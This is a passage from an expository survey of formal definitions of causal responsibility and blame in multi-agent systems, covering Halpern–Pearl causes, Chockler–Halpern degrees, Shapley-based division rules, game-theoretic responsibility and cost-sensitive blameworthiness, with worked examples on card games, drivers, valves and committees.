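- **Counterfactual eligibility:** an action can be part of a cause only if its agent had the same information in the recorded run and in the counterfactual world. "Information" means whatever the agent's policy uses to choose an action.
- **Actual cause-witness minimality:** the cause and the actions held fixed must be minimal together, so that no smaller combination would also have prevented the outcome.

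The but-for verdict on the poisoner fails the first requirement because the assassin knew at the second chance that the water was poisoned, but in the counterfactual world it was clean. The Halpern–Pearl verdict on the bodyguard fails the second requirement because it changes both the bodyguard's action and the assassin's, when changing the assassin's alone would have been enough.

Their own definition meets both requirements by dividing a but-for cause into two parts.

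1. Find a minimal set of actions, with replacements, that would have prevented the outcome if every other action had followed from the agents' policies.
2. For each action in the set, compare the agent's information in the two worlds.
3. If the information is the same, the action is part of the cause. If it differs, the action belongs to the contingency, the conditions under which the cause made a difference.

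The earliest action in the set always belongs to the cause, because nothing before it has changed. An action in the contingency can take any value, whereas Halpern's version allows only the recorded one.

| Case | But-for test | Modified Halpern–Pearl | Triantafyllou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| poisoner | first poisoning and later restraint, together | first poisoning | first poisoning |
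| bodyguard | assassin's choice of drink | assassin's choice; separately, bodyguard's choice | assassin's choice of drink |

Comparing information can be difficult in practice. In the earlier example, a driver fails to brake for a pedestrian while another car follows close behind. Suppose that the outcome is a collision of any kind, and that the driver behind would not have braked in time if the front car had stopped. The two failures to brake are then a but-for cause together. If the driver behind would have seen the brake lights but reacted too slowly, that driver's information differs between the actual world and the one where the front car stops, so only the front driver's failure is a cause. If the driver behind was looking at a phone and would have seen nothing, the information is the same in both worlds, and both failures are part of the cause. It is reasonable to treat the inattentive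 driver more harshly, but a recording of the two cars is unlikely to show whether the driver behind was inattentive or slow to react.

### What a defender of Halpern–Pearl can reply

One reply is to rule out far-fetched counterfactual worlds. Halpern discusses a similar case in which an assassin poisons a drink only because it already contains the antidote, and the victim survives. All three versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of survival, although the victim would have been in no danger without it. The witness, meaning the counterfactual world that supports this verdict, is one in which the drink has no antidote and the assassin poisons it anyway. Halpern excludes it by requiring a witness to be at least as normal as what actually happened.

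Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that this rule excludes too much in their example. In both witnesses, the poison and the antidote end up in the same drink, which is abnormal for an assassin who is watching and wants to kill. Excluding such worlds clears both the bodyguard and the assassin, so nobody's action counts as a cause of the death. To avoid this, a defender of the rule would need a reason to call one of the two worlds more normal than the other, and the story offers no obvious one.

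A better reply is that the bodyguard's action was a cause in one legitimate sense. The poisoned wine killed the victim partly because the antidote was in the other glass. Whether the bodyguard could have saved the victim is a different question. Halpern says nobody can argue convincingly that any definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that it is useful. An engineer who wants to know how a harm came about may well find the bodyguard's action relevant, but an investigator who wants to hold someone responsible has more reason to follow Triantafyllou and colleagues.

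A defender can also leave the distinction to a later step, which grades causes by their importance. The grading that most authors use would give the assassin a score of 1 and the bodyguard ½. That is an improvement, but ½ is still high, because the victim would have died whatever the bodyguard did.

### Grading causes

This grading is Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

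An action's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that action. An action that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before one more vote matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 1001–0 victory, it would be 1/501.

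The degrees of responsibility add up to 6 in the close election and to less than 2 in the landslide, so they are not shares of a fixed total. The two drivers who collide at a crossing get 1 each and the two valve operators get ½ each, although all four had a Shapley score of 0.5. Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the measure to check fault tolerance, because the failure of a component with a degree of 1 would by itself change the result.

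Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. The exact numbers are less certain because they depend on which alternative worlds the investigator can consider. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if these include a world in which she doesn't throw and Billy's perfectly aimed rock somehow misses. If that world is too unreasonable to count, her throw matters only when Billy doesn't throw, so her degree is ½.

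When an agent acts many times, its responsibility for those actions has to be combined into a single score. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the largest value of m/k across the causes, where k is here the number of actions in the cause and its contingency, and m is the number of actions in the cause that belong to the agent. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing failures in autonomous multi-agent systems, uses the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to find which messages caused a failure. It gives an agent 1/k for the smallest cause that contains one of its messages, and drops any cause that is not confirmed when the system is rerun with those messages changed. The two formulas give different scores to an agent that made two mistakes, either of which was enough to cause the failure. Only the two mistakes together count as a cause, so the agent scores 2/2 = 1 under the first formula and ½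 under the second. The score of ½ is hard to justify when no other agent was involved.

### Counting all the causes

The degree of responsibility depends only on an agent's best single cause, not on how many causes the agent belongs to. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) illustrates this with three players. Players 1 and 3 could have changed the outcome together, and so could players 2 and 3. All three have a degree of responsibility of ½, although player 3 belongs to both pairs.

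Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose a family of scores that takes a weighted average over every combination of a cause and a witness:

score for agent i = Σ b_c × (m_c / k_c) / Σ b_c

For each combination c, b_c is its weight and m_c is the number of agent i's actions in the cause. The denominator k_c is the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency, excluding agent i's actions in the contingency.

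The exception stops agents from benefiting from their own bad intentions. Under the Chockler–Halpern score, the poisoner who would have tried again gets ½, because saving the victim requires two interventions, while one who would have given up after one attempt gets 1. With the exception, both get 1. But other people's hypothetical mistakes can still lower an agent's score. The driver who failed to brake for the pedestrian gets ½ if the driver behind would have reacted too slowly to the brake lights.

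### Who lost the card game?

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a team version of the bidding game Goofspiel. Each of four players holds cards numbered 1 to N. In every round, a prize card from the same range is turned over and each player bids one card. The team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize, and the team with more points after N rounds wins the game. The researchers fixed the policies of one team's two agents and examined only games that this team failed to win. They treated the opponents as part of the environment and used a Gumbel-max model to carry the opponents' random choices over to the alternatives.

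One five-card game shows how much the weights matter. The prizes appeared in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, everyone matched every prize, and the game ended 0–0. The researchers list 19 combinations of a cause and a witness under their definition. The first agent could have won the game for the team by opening with a 1 or a 2 instead of a 5, which would have given up the biggest prize but saved a strong card for later. The second agent could have opened with a 1, 2 or 3, but only if one of the two agents had also played a particular card in a later round. Applying each formula to the published list gives these scores:

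| What counts | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| best single cause (Chockler–Halpern) | 1 | 0.50 |
| each cause once | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| each cause and set of replacement actions once | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| every combination equally | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| every combination, weighted by the points gained | 0.29 | 0.66 |

The first agent has twice the second's responsibility in the top row but less than half of it in the bottom row. The first agent could have changed the result more easily, while the second had more ways to change it, and the formulas differ in which they weight more heavily. Counting the ways also makes the score depend on how the investigator lists the actions. Cards are naturally separate, but an investigator could list a driver's braking as one option or ten, and listing ten would give that driver's causes more weight.

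The main experiment covered 250 games, 50 for each deck size from four to eight cards. Both older definitions often violated the two requirements. In each six-card game, the two agents took 12 actions. In at least half of these games, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition treated two or more of the 12 actions as parts of causes when the agents' information had changed, and the but-for test did so for three or more. The Halpern–Pearl definition also produced at least four non-minimal causes in most of the six-card games, which typically had 13 or more causes.

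Correcting these violations changed the two agents' responsibility by a maximum of 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method. Each maximum is the sum of both agents' changes in the game where responsibility changed most. The Chockler–Halpern score was the most sensitive to actions taken with different information, but removing non-minimal causes changed it in only one of the 250 games.

The experiment shows that the choice of definition can greatly affect who appears responsible. It can't show which definition is right, because the researchers counted violations of their own requirements, which their definition satisfies by design.

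Earlier work found the causes by exhaustive search and considered only combinations of up to four actions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) looks for a method that uses the same definition but needs less computation. Finding every cause is especially important for scores that average over all of them, since missing some can change the result. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) gives a procedure for listing every cause under the Halpern–Pearl approach. It can rule out many candidates early, but the computation it needs still grows exponentially in the worst case.

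### Active and passive responsibility

Another approach asks what the agents had the power to prevent. Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, distinguish three kinds of causal responsibility, using definitions from Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*:

- An agent is actively responsible if, given what it did, the others could not have prevented the outcome.
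- An agent is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome while everyone else's actions stayed the same.
- An agent is contributively responsible if it belonged to a group whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and the actions of the rest of the group would not have guaranteed it.

In Parker and colleagues' versions, nobody is responsible for something that was bound to happen anyway. Contributive responsibility covers cases that active and passive responsibility miss. Suppose three men push a car off a cliff when any two of them would have been enough. No man is actively responsible, because the other two could have stopped pushing. No man is passively responsible either, because the car would have gone over without him. But any two of the men form a group that needed both members to push the car over, so all three are contributively responsible.

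| Case | Active | Passive | Contributive | Chockler–Halpern degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two drivers collide only if both go | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| a tank overflows if either of two valves is open | yes | no | yes | ½ |
| three men push a car, and two would be enough | no | no | yes | ½ |

Each driver at the crossing could have prevented the collision, but neither made it inevitable. Each tank operator made the overflow inevitable and couldn't have prevented it alone. The last two rows have the same Chockler–Halpern degree, so an investigator who reports only that number doesn't distinguish an operator who guaranteed the harm from a man who only helped cause it.

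Parker and colleagues prove that if an outcome was avoidable, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. Contributive responsibility resembles a test from legal theory for whether an act was a necessary element of a sufficient set. Mu and Najib use the same test to decide who is responsible at all before they calculate Shapley values. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of this test agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition. These conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered.

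Chance makes it harder to say what an agent could have prevented. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical adviser whose patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment. Three treatments would reduce this to 55%, 30% or 10%. If the adviser picks the first and the patient dies, the adviser is not responsible under a strict test of prevention, because no treatment guaranteed survival. Gladyshev and colleagues therefore propose holding agents responsible for not choosing the safest option, whether or not harm follows. The adviser would be responsible by this standard. They also offer a more lenient test, under which agents are responsible only if they increase the existing risk. This would clear the adviser, since even the worst treatment was slightly better than none.

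Passive responsibility also brings back the problem of the bodyguard. With the assassin's action fixed, the bodyguard could have saved the victim by putting the antidote in the wine, and is therefore passively responsible for the death. The assassin is also passively responsible, because poisoning the water would have prevented the death. Neither is actively responsible, because each could have prevented the death given what the other did, so both get the same verdict.

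The answer changes if the investigator fixes the assassin's policy instead of the action. According to Parker and colleagues, *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* takes this approach by fixing the other agents' strategies. The assassin's policy is to poison whichever drink has no antidote, so the victim dies whatever the bodyguard does. That makes the assassin actively responsible and clears the bodyguard. But fixing the policy requires evidence of what the assassin would have done if the antidote had gone into the wine, which the recording of a single poisoning doesn't provide.

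## Dividing responsibility among agents and time steps

An investigator who builds a counterfactual world for each group of agents that could have deviated gets one number per group, and twenty agents can form more than a million groups. A verdict usually requires one number per agent. Whether those numbers should add up to a fixed total depends on their purpose. A court that splits the cost of a crash between two insurers needs shares that sum to 100%. An engineer deciding where to add safeguards doesn't, because if two drivers could each have prevented a collision, it is worth adding safeguards for both.

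### Five division rules

In 2021, Triantafyllou and colleagues compared five rules for turning group results into individual scores. The rules base these scores on a joint policy's expected performance, not on a single trajectory, so two drivers who always run red lights each get the same score whether or not they crash that day.

The quantity to divide is the shortfall, the gap between the expected return of the best joint policy and that of the agents' actual policies. For a group S, let Δ(S) be the part of the shortfall that S could have recovered by switching to its best policy while everyone else kept theirs. The rules use Δ in different ways:

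- The **Shapley value** averages an agent's marginal contribution over all joining orders.
- The **Banzhaf index** averages it over all the groups the agent could join, and counts every group equally.
- **Marginal contribution** is Δ for the agent alone.
- **Max-efficient rationality** hands out as much blame as possible without giving any group more than its own Δ.
- **Average participation**, their own proposal, splits each group's Δ equally among those members who make a difference to at least one group, then averages over all groups.

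The rules also work on a single event if an investigator supplies Δ from it. The cases below come from earlier sections. In each, the harm was certain and fully avoidable, so the shortfall is 1.

| Rule | Each driver at the crossing | Each operator at the two-valve tank | Main valve, and each of two feeders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67, 0.17 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75, 0.25 |
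| marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| max-efficient rationality | any split of 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| average participation | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33, 0.19 |

The agents' marginal contributions add up to twice the shortfall at the crossing and to zero at the two-valve tank. The Banzhaf scores for the last case add up to 1.25. Only the Shapley values add up to exactly 1 every time, but they assign each operator at the two-valve tank 0.5 for something neither could have prevented alone.

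### Properties that can't all hold

Triantafyllou and colleagues state what a fair rule might have to satisfy and check each rule against the list.

| Property | Shapley | Banzhaf | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scores add up to the shortfall | yes | no | no | no | weaker form |
| scores never exceed the shortfall | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
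| no group gets more than it could have recovered | no | no | no | yes | no |
| equal contributors get equal scores | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| agents who never make a difference get 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| larger marginal contributions never lower a score | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| performing better never raises an agent's own score | no | no | yes | no | weaker form |

No rule can have all four of these properties: scores that add up to the shortfall, equal treatment, a score of 0 for agents who never make a difference, and no penalty for performing better. The proof uses two agents who each choose 0, 1 or 2. The reward is 0 if both choose 0, 0.9 if either chooses 1, and 2 otherwise.

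Suppose agent 2 chooses 0. If agent 1 also chooses 0, the shortfall is 2. Either agent could have recovered all of it by choosing 2, so equal treatment gives each a score of 1. If agent 1 chooses 1 instead, the reward rises to 0.9 and the shortfall drops to 1.1. But agent 2 can no longer change anything, so its score must be 0 and agent 1 gets the whole 1.1. Agent 1's score therefore rises from 1 to 1.1 even though its choice improved the result.

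The higher score is defensible as an explanation of a past failure, because by choosing 1, agent 1 also took away agent 2's chance to prevent it. But it is a bad way to motivate agent 1, so a designer who penalises agents according to their scores should worry about it.

The conflict also appeared in a simulation. One agent steered through a grid in which some cells carried penalties, and a second agent could override it for a small penalty. The second agent chose the best policy given its belief about the first, and the researchers varied how accurate this belief was. The second agent got the least blame when its belief was correct under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index, where it could have reduced its blame by acting on a false belief.

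A second simulation tested cooperation. Four agents always made the wrong choice, and the number who would have had to switch to fix the result ranged from one to four. When one was enough, marginal contribution assigned more blame than the total shortfall. When two were necessary, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned none, while the Banzhaf index assigned too much. Average participation never assigned more than the shortfall, but it assigned much less blame as more agents had to cooperate.

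All of this assumes that the investigator knows the agents' policies. When the researchers used estimates instead, the Shapley value typically assigned someone too much blame. They propose a cautious version of each rule, named after the jurist William Blackstone, who preferred letting ten guilty people go to punishing one innocent person. It gives each agent the lowest score that any policy compatible with the data would produce. This keeps anyone from getting too much blame, but the total blame shrinks as the uncertainty grows, and for marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality it fell to zero even with small estimation errors. A single recorded crash is compatible with so many policies that the cautious scores would probably be close to zero under every rule.

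### Agents that weigh responsibility against reward

Mu and Najib use the Shapley value to divide responsibility among agents in stochastic games, where all agents choose at once and what happens next depends partly on chance. Their measure of responsibility is "backward" because it starts from an outcome. The agents' scores add up to the avoidable part of that outcome's probability, so the total varies from case to case.

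Widening the definition of an avoidable outcome can lower an agent's responsibility, contrary to the claim that it never does. Suppose a driver carries on and is certain to hit a pedestrian, whereas swerving would have spared the pedestrian but had a 0.9 chance of scraping a parked car. The driver's responsibility is 1 − 0 = 1 for hitting the pedestrian, but 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for hitting anything. An investigator can therefore reduce the driver's score by 90% by recording the outcome as "a collision".

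Mu and Najib then let agents anticipate their scores. Each agent maximises

utility = expected payoff − λ × degree of responsibility

where λ says how much the agent cares about responsibility. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own. At the snowy junction, braking is worth 3 to A1 and 1 to A2, not braking is worth 2 and 3, and a crash costs them 3 and 1. With λ = 10, the published equilibrium has A1 braking 42% of the time and A2 62.5%.

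These strategies would produce a crash about half the time. The published calculation goes wrong because its formula for the probability of a crash gives zero when neither vehicle brakes, although the same paper correctly gives 1 elsewhere. If x₁ and x₂ are the probabilities that each vehicle brakes, the paper's own definition gives

responsibility of A1 = (1 − x₁)(0.64 − 0.16x₂)

responsibility of A2 = (1 − x₂)(0.24 − 0.16x₁)

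A1 always does better by braking. When A1 brakes, A2 gives up a payoff of 2 by braking too, and lowers both the probability of a crash and its own responsibility by just 0.08. With λ = 10, these reductions are worth 0.08 + 0.8 = 0.88, which is less than 2, so A2 drives on and the probability of a crash is 0.2. A2 brakes only when λ exceeds 24. Because its brakes are poor, A2 bears less responsibility and so has less incentive to brake.

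### Groups that could have guaranteed a better result

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, by Baier, Funke and Majumdar, assigns a group of players the value 1 if the group could have ensured that the outcome didn't happen, and 0 otherwise. It doesn't measure changes in probability. The Shapley value then divides the 1 among the players. The paper models the situation as a tree of moves in which a player may be unable to tell some positions apart, so the analysis can account for what each player knew.

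One framework defines three kinds of responsibility. Forward responsibility belongs to a minimal group that could have guaranteed avoiding the outcome from the start. Strategic backward responsibility belongs to a minimal group that could have guaranteed avoiding it from some point in the recorded play, given what its members knew. Causal backward responsibility belongs to a minimal group that could have avoided the outcome with a different strategy, regardless of what its members knew, if the others had kept their strategies and chance events had turned out as they did in the recorded play.

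Their running example is a coin game. Player 1 picks mode A or mode B. In mode A, players 2 and 3 each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. In mode B, a coin toss replaces player 2, and player 3 sees the result before choosing. The outcome is bad if player 3's choice doesn't match player 2's choice in mode A or the coin in mode B. For the causal row below, suppose player 3 would have matched the coin in mode B.

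| Recorded play | Kind of responsibility | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mode A, mismatch | strategic | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| mode A, mismatch | causal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| mode B, mismatch | strategic | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In mode A, any one player could have produced a match by acting differently, so the causal shares are equal. But nobody knew this at the time. Guaranteeing a match required player 3 to cooperate with one of the others, so player 3 has the largest strategic share.

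The shares sum to 1 unless even the whole group couldn't have guaranteed a better result. The group couldn't have done so at the snowy junction, because both vehicles might slide, so neither has any strategic responsibility for driving straight on. Mu and Najib's scores of 0.64 and 0.24 are more useful there. For a recorded play without such chance events, the game tree has the advantage of making it possible to excuse players for what they couldn't have known. Baier, Funke and Majumdar warn against comparing the shares across plays, models or kinds of responsibility.

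They also object to Halpern's verdict on Suzy and Billy, because it clears Billy by holding fixed something that isn't anybody's choice. They argue that if two assassins fire at the same moment, both would be morally and legally responsible, whichever bullet lands first. Their method compares only strategies, so it assigns each assassin half the responsibility.

### Single actions as the players

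An agent's score doesn't show when the agent went wrong. Tang and colleagues score every action separately, so they can add up the scores by agent or by time step.

The alternative runs replace some actions with safe ones and replay the rest unchanged, so agents never change their decisions in response. If one agent's panic selling prompts nine others to sell, their sales remain in the run even when the first agent's sale is replaced, and the first agent gets no responsibility for prompting them. An early action can score highly only if it changes the simulated economy, such as prices or savings.

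The totals also depend on how finely the investigator divides time. In the two-step version of the rear-end collision, the lorry driver and the uncle get half each. If the lorry closes the gap over two steps, and a safe action at either step would have prevented the crash, there are three necessary actions and the lorry driver's total is two thirds. If either step alone would have closed the gap, his total falls to one third.

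Exact Shapley values cannot feasibly be computed for full runs, because ten agents acting for about 34 steps take some 340 actions, which can form around 10¹⁰² groups. Tang and colleagues estimate the values by random sampling, which requires computation proportional to the number of samples times the number of actions. They checked the estimates in small runs with 20 actions, where exact calculation is possible. With 1,000 samples, the average cosine similarity between the estimated and exact scores, which is 1 when the two sets are proportional, was above 0.99 for every model. With ten samples, it was sometimes as low as 0.66.

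To test the scores, they replaced the three or ten actions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the risk fell. They compared the Shapley scores with random scores, two methods that ask a language model, and AgenTracer. Across three simulated societies and five language models, the Shapley scores produced the biggest drop in 10 of 15 cases with three replacements and 14 of 15 with ten, and AgenTracer produced the biggest drop in the rest. In the financial market with Llama 3.1, for example, replacing AgenTracer's top three actions reduced the risk by 45%, compared with 17% for the top three Shapley actions.

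The result supports the method, but the test favours it by using the same safe actions and replay rule as the scores, so it can't detect errors that come from either. The test also measures something slightly different from the Shapley value. It removes a few actions from an otherwise complete run, whereas the Shapley value averages over runs with any number of actions removed. An action with several substitutes can have a substantial average effect and still make no difference when it is removed from the full run.

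Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events, because the Gini coefficient of the agents' scores was often above 0.4. This coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when all scores are the same size. However, scores drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero would give a coefficient a little under 0.4. The averages for the simulated economy, from 0.46 to 0.61, are therefore some evidence of concentration, but those for the social network, from 0.33 to 0.40, are not.

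### Why small samples of agents mislead

Real social networks have millions of users, far too many for re-running groups. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a continuous relative of the Shapley value, the Aumann–Shapley value, which requires no re-runs. It needs a formula f that turns all users' features into one number, such as how much attention a topic gets. Every user's features z then grow together from zero to their observed values, and each user is credited with the part of the growth in f that comes from their own:

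φᵢ = Σ (over features d) zᵢ,d × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂zᵢ,d (τz) dτ

For the attention formula, this takes about nine milliseconds for a million users, compared with about 15 minutes for a sampled Shapley value.

The researchers applied the method to two weeks of public data from 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky. On one technology topic, the 10% of users with the most followers got 24% of the credit for the attention. In panels of 100 users drawn from the most visible 5%, which resemble the samples that small simulations often use, the 10% with the most followers got 48%.

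Much of this is simply because the panel contains more prominent people. The share of the top 1% rises by about 20 percentage points even when the formula is a plain average over users, in which case one scaling factor converts every panel member's score into their score in the full population. The paper proves that such a factor always exists for averages but not for formulas in general. Variance, which researchers use to measure polarisation, shows why. A user with a combined level of reach and activity g gets a score proportional to g × (g − average), and the average depends on who else is in the sample:

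| User's level g | Population with average 1 | Panel with average 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 | 2 × (2 − 3) = −2 |
| 4 | 4 × (4 − 1) = 12 | 4 × (4 − 3) = 4 |

One user's score changes sign and the other's falls by two thirds, so no single factor can correct both. In the Bluesky data, even the best factor left a relative error of about 0.9 for variance. The error was only 0.046 for random panels of 100 users, so for this formula the biased choice of users caused far more error than the small number of users. But random panels still understated the top 1%'s share of the credit for attention on the technology topic, giving an average of 0.8% compared with 3.7% in the full data.

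The paper explicitly doesn't claim that a user with a high score caused anything. Its attention formula divides a third of the credit according to the logarithm of follower counts, so a celebrity who never mentioned the topic still gets some credit. To treat these scores as measures of responsibility, an investigator would have to show separately what would have happened if the user had behaved differently.

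### Splitting a harmful act among redundant agents

Leaving agents out of a sample can distort everyone's score, and so can deliberately adding agents. Suppose ten software agents can each send out a stolen file, and each will do so if the others haven't. If any one of them is removed, another will send the file. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) call it "attribution laundering" when someone spreads a harmful act over interchangeable agents until none of them is a but-for cause.

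Their proposal is a design for recording and investigating systems of AI agents. For any group S, the investigator re-runs the system without S, lets the remaining agents respond, and takes v(S) to be the drop in the probability of harm. A "synergy residual" then compares removing everyone at once with removing the agents one at a time:

ρ = ( v(all agents) − Σ v(each agent alone) ) / v(all agents)

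In the ten-agent case, v is 0 for each agent alone and 1 for all ten together, so ρ is 1. This value indicates that the combination produced the harm, but it does not assign the harm to any individual agent. Sardianos and colleagues would publish ρ alongside the Shapley shares, which do assign it. Each agent's share falls from 0.1 with ten agents to 0.01 with a hundred, while ρ stays at 1.

Adding up the shares of agents with the same owner doesn't always repair the dilution. At the tank with a main valve and two feeders, the feeder operators' shares total 0.33. If one company runs both feeders and the investigator treats it as a single player, its share is 0.5, because either the company or the main operator could have prevented the overflow alone. The company can therefore reduce its share by a third by using a separate agent for each valve, unless the investigator groups agents by owner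 before calculating the shares.

The residual can miss redundancy too.

| Case | Effect of removing each agent alone | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| two drivers at the crossing | 1, 1 | −1 |
| two-valve tank | 0, 0 | 1 |
| main valve and two feeders | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

In the last case, the feeders back each other up as the valves in the two-valve tank do, but the main operator's individual effect accounts for the whole total, which hides the redundancy. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how ρ behaves in such mixed systems. They have neither built the design nor calibrated the residual. They also expect false alarms, because engineers duplicate agents for reliability. If a hospital runs three copies of a dosing agent so that one failure can't interrupt treatment, and all three would recommend the same overdose, ρ is 1 even though nobody tried to hide anything.

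## From causal responsibility to blame

Naumov's uncle could have prevented the collision at the yellow light by driving on, but few people would blame him for braking. Agents who could have prevented a harm often have a good excuse. A doctor may not have known that a drug was dangerous for a particular patient, a bystander may have been able to save somebody only by dying, and a driver with a green light may have relied on the cross traffic to stop. Three formal theories, from 2004, 2018 and 2019, represent such excuses as terms in a calculation.

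### Expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern measure blame by how much responsibility an agent could have expected its action to carry:

degree of blame = Σ (over situations u) Pr(u) × degree of responsibility in u

A situation u is a full description of the facts and how the world works, and Pr(u) is the probability the agent assigned to u before acting. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), calculated as if the agent had taken its recorded action in that situation.

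In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds a live bullet, the other nine hold blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

The formula also applies when people rely on each other. Suppose two drivers collide at a crossing because both went, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. One had a green light and thought there was a 1% chance that somebody would come through on red. The other ran the red light and thought there was a 90% chance of cross traffic. The first driver's degree of blame is 0.01 and the second's is 0.9.

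But a driver who ran the red light firmly believing that everybody else would brake would also get 0.01. To avoid this, the investigator can replace the agent's actual beliefs with the ones it should have had. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 relative to what the doctor believed, but high relative to what the doctor would have believed after reading the literature and taking the patient's blood pressure. The investigator could also use the doctor's beliefs after the death, which usually give a higher score than the original beliefs because the death is evidence that the drug was dangerous. Legal theories have used all three sets of beliefs.

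### The cost of acting differently

Expected responsibility takes no account of what the alternative would have cost the agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add this. If a is the recorded action and a′ an alternative, they first calculate how much more likely the agent thought the bad outcome was after a:

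δ = max( 0, Pr(outcome after a) − Pr(outcome after a′) )

They then reduce δ according to the extra cost of a′:

blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × ( N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a)) ) / N

c is the expected cost of an action, which can include effort, time, distress and danger. N is larger than the cost of any available action. The agent's overall score is the highest score that any alternative gives.

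Suppose Bob could have saved Tom, but only by giving up his own life. Bob does nothing and Tom dies, so δ is 1. If losing Bob's life counts as a cost of 90 and N is 100, his blameworthiness is 0.1. If N is 900, it is 0.9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation, so whoever chooses N largely decides how much the cost excuses Bob.

The score also depends on the outcome in question. In another example, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. If somebody pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth person's risk of death will fall to 0.2. If pulling the lever has no downside, an agent who doesn't pull it has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

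### Blame in groups

Neither theory works well when agents could have prevented a harm only by acting together. Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do. Because no fisherman expected to make a difference, each has a blameworthiness close to 0, although together they destroyed the stock.

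Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, therefore score groups first. Let E be the probabilities of what would happen without coordination, and E′ the probabilities that a group G could have brought about by coordinating, for instance by installing sensors to monitor catches. Then

group blame = max (over all E′) of δ × ( N − max(0, c(G, E′) − c(G, E)) ) / N

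where δ is now the drop in the probability of the outcome from E to E′. The cost includes the effort of coordinating, so fishermen who share no common language would still have little blame. The Shapley value then divides the blame of the full group among its members.

In their worked example, a committee of seven votes on a bill that needs four votes to pass. Members 1 to 5 vote no, so the bill fails. Members 1 and 2 have the same causal responsibility, a Chockler–Halpern degree of ½, because one other member would have had to switch before either vote mattered. Both also believed that each of the other six members would vote yes with a probability of 60%, and that each person who joined a persuasion campaign would raise all these probabilities by five percentage points at a cost of 100. They differed only in the extra cost of voting yes, which was 2,000 for member 1 and 500 for member 2.

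Take member 1 acting alone. If she votes no, the bill needs four of the other six votes and has a 54% chance of passing. If she campaigns and votes yes, it needs three, each now 65% likely, and the chance rises to 88%. The published figures fit N = 5,000, so her blame as a group of one is 0.338 × (5,000 − 2,100)/5,000 = 0.196. For member 2, the extra cost is only 600 and the result is 0.298. Repeating this for larger groups gives what each adds on joining:

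| Members already in the group | Member 1 adds | Member 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.196 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.115 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| average | 0.073 | 0.120 |

Member 2 gets more blame because switching was easier for her. The two columns match from the fifth member onwards, because a group that large does better by campaigning and leaving her vote unchanged.

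Other members' scores are less intuitive. Member 3 also faced a cost of 2,000 but thought that campaigning was less effective. This lowers the whole group's blame from 0.390 to 0.317. Yet her own score is 0.079, slightly above member 1's, because her vote mattered more when persuasion worked less well. Member 6 voted yes but still gets 0.022 because she could have campaigned. Each score is calculated separately, using that member's own beliefs and costs, so the scores needn't add up to any group total.

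### Starting from what the agent knew

Given the committee's actual votes, if member 1 alone had switched, the bill would have had three votes and still failed. But from her position before the vote, switching would have raised its chance of passing from 54% to 82%. To judge blame, an investigator has to build the comparison as follows.

1. Start from what the agent knew when it acted, or should have known.
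2. Give the other agents the behaviour that the agent had reason to expect.
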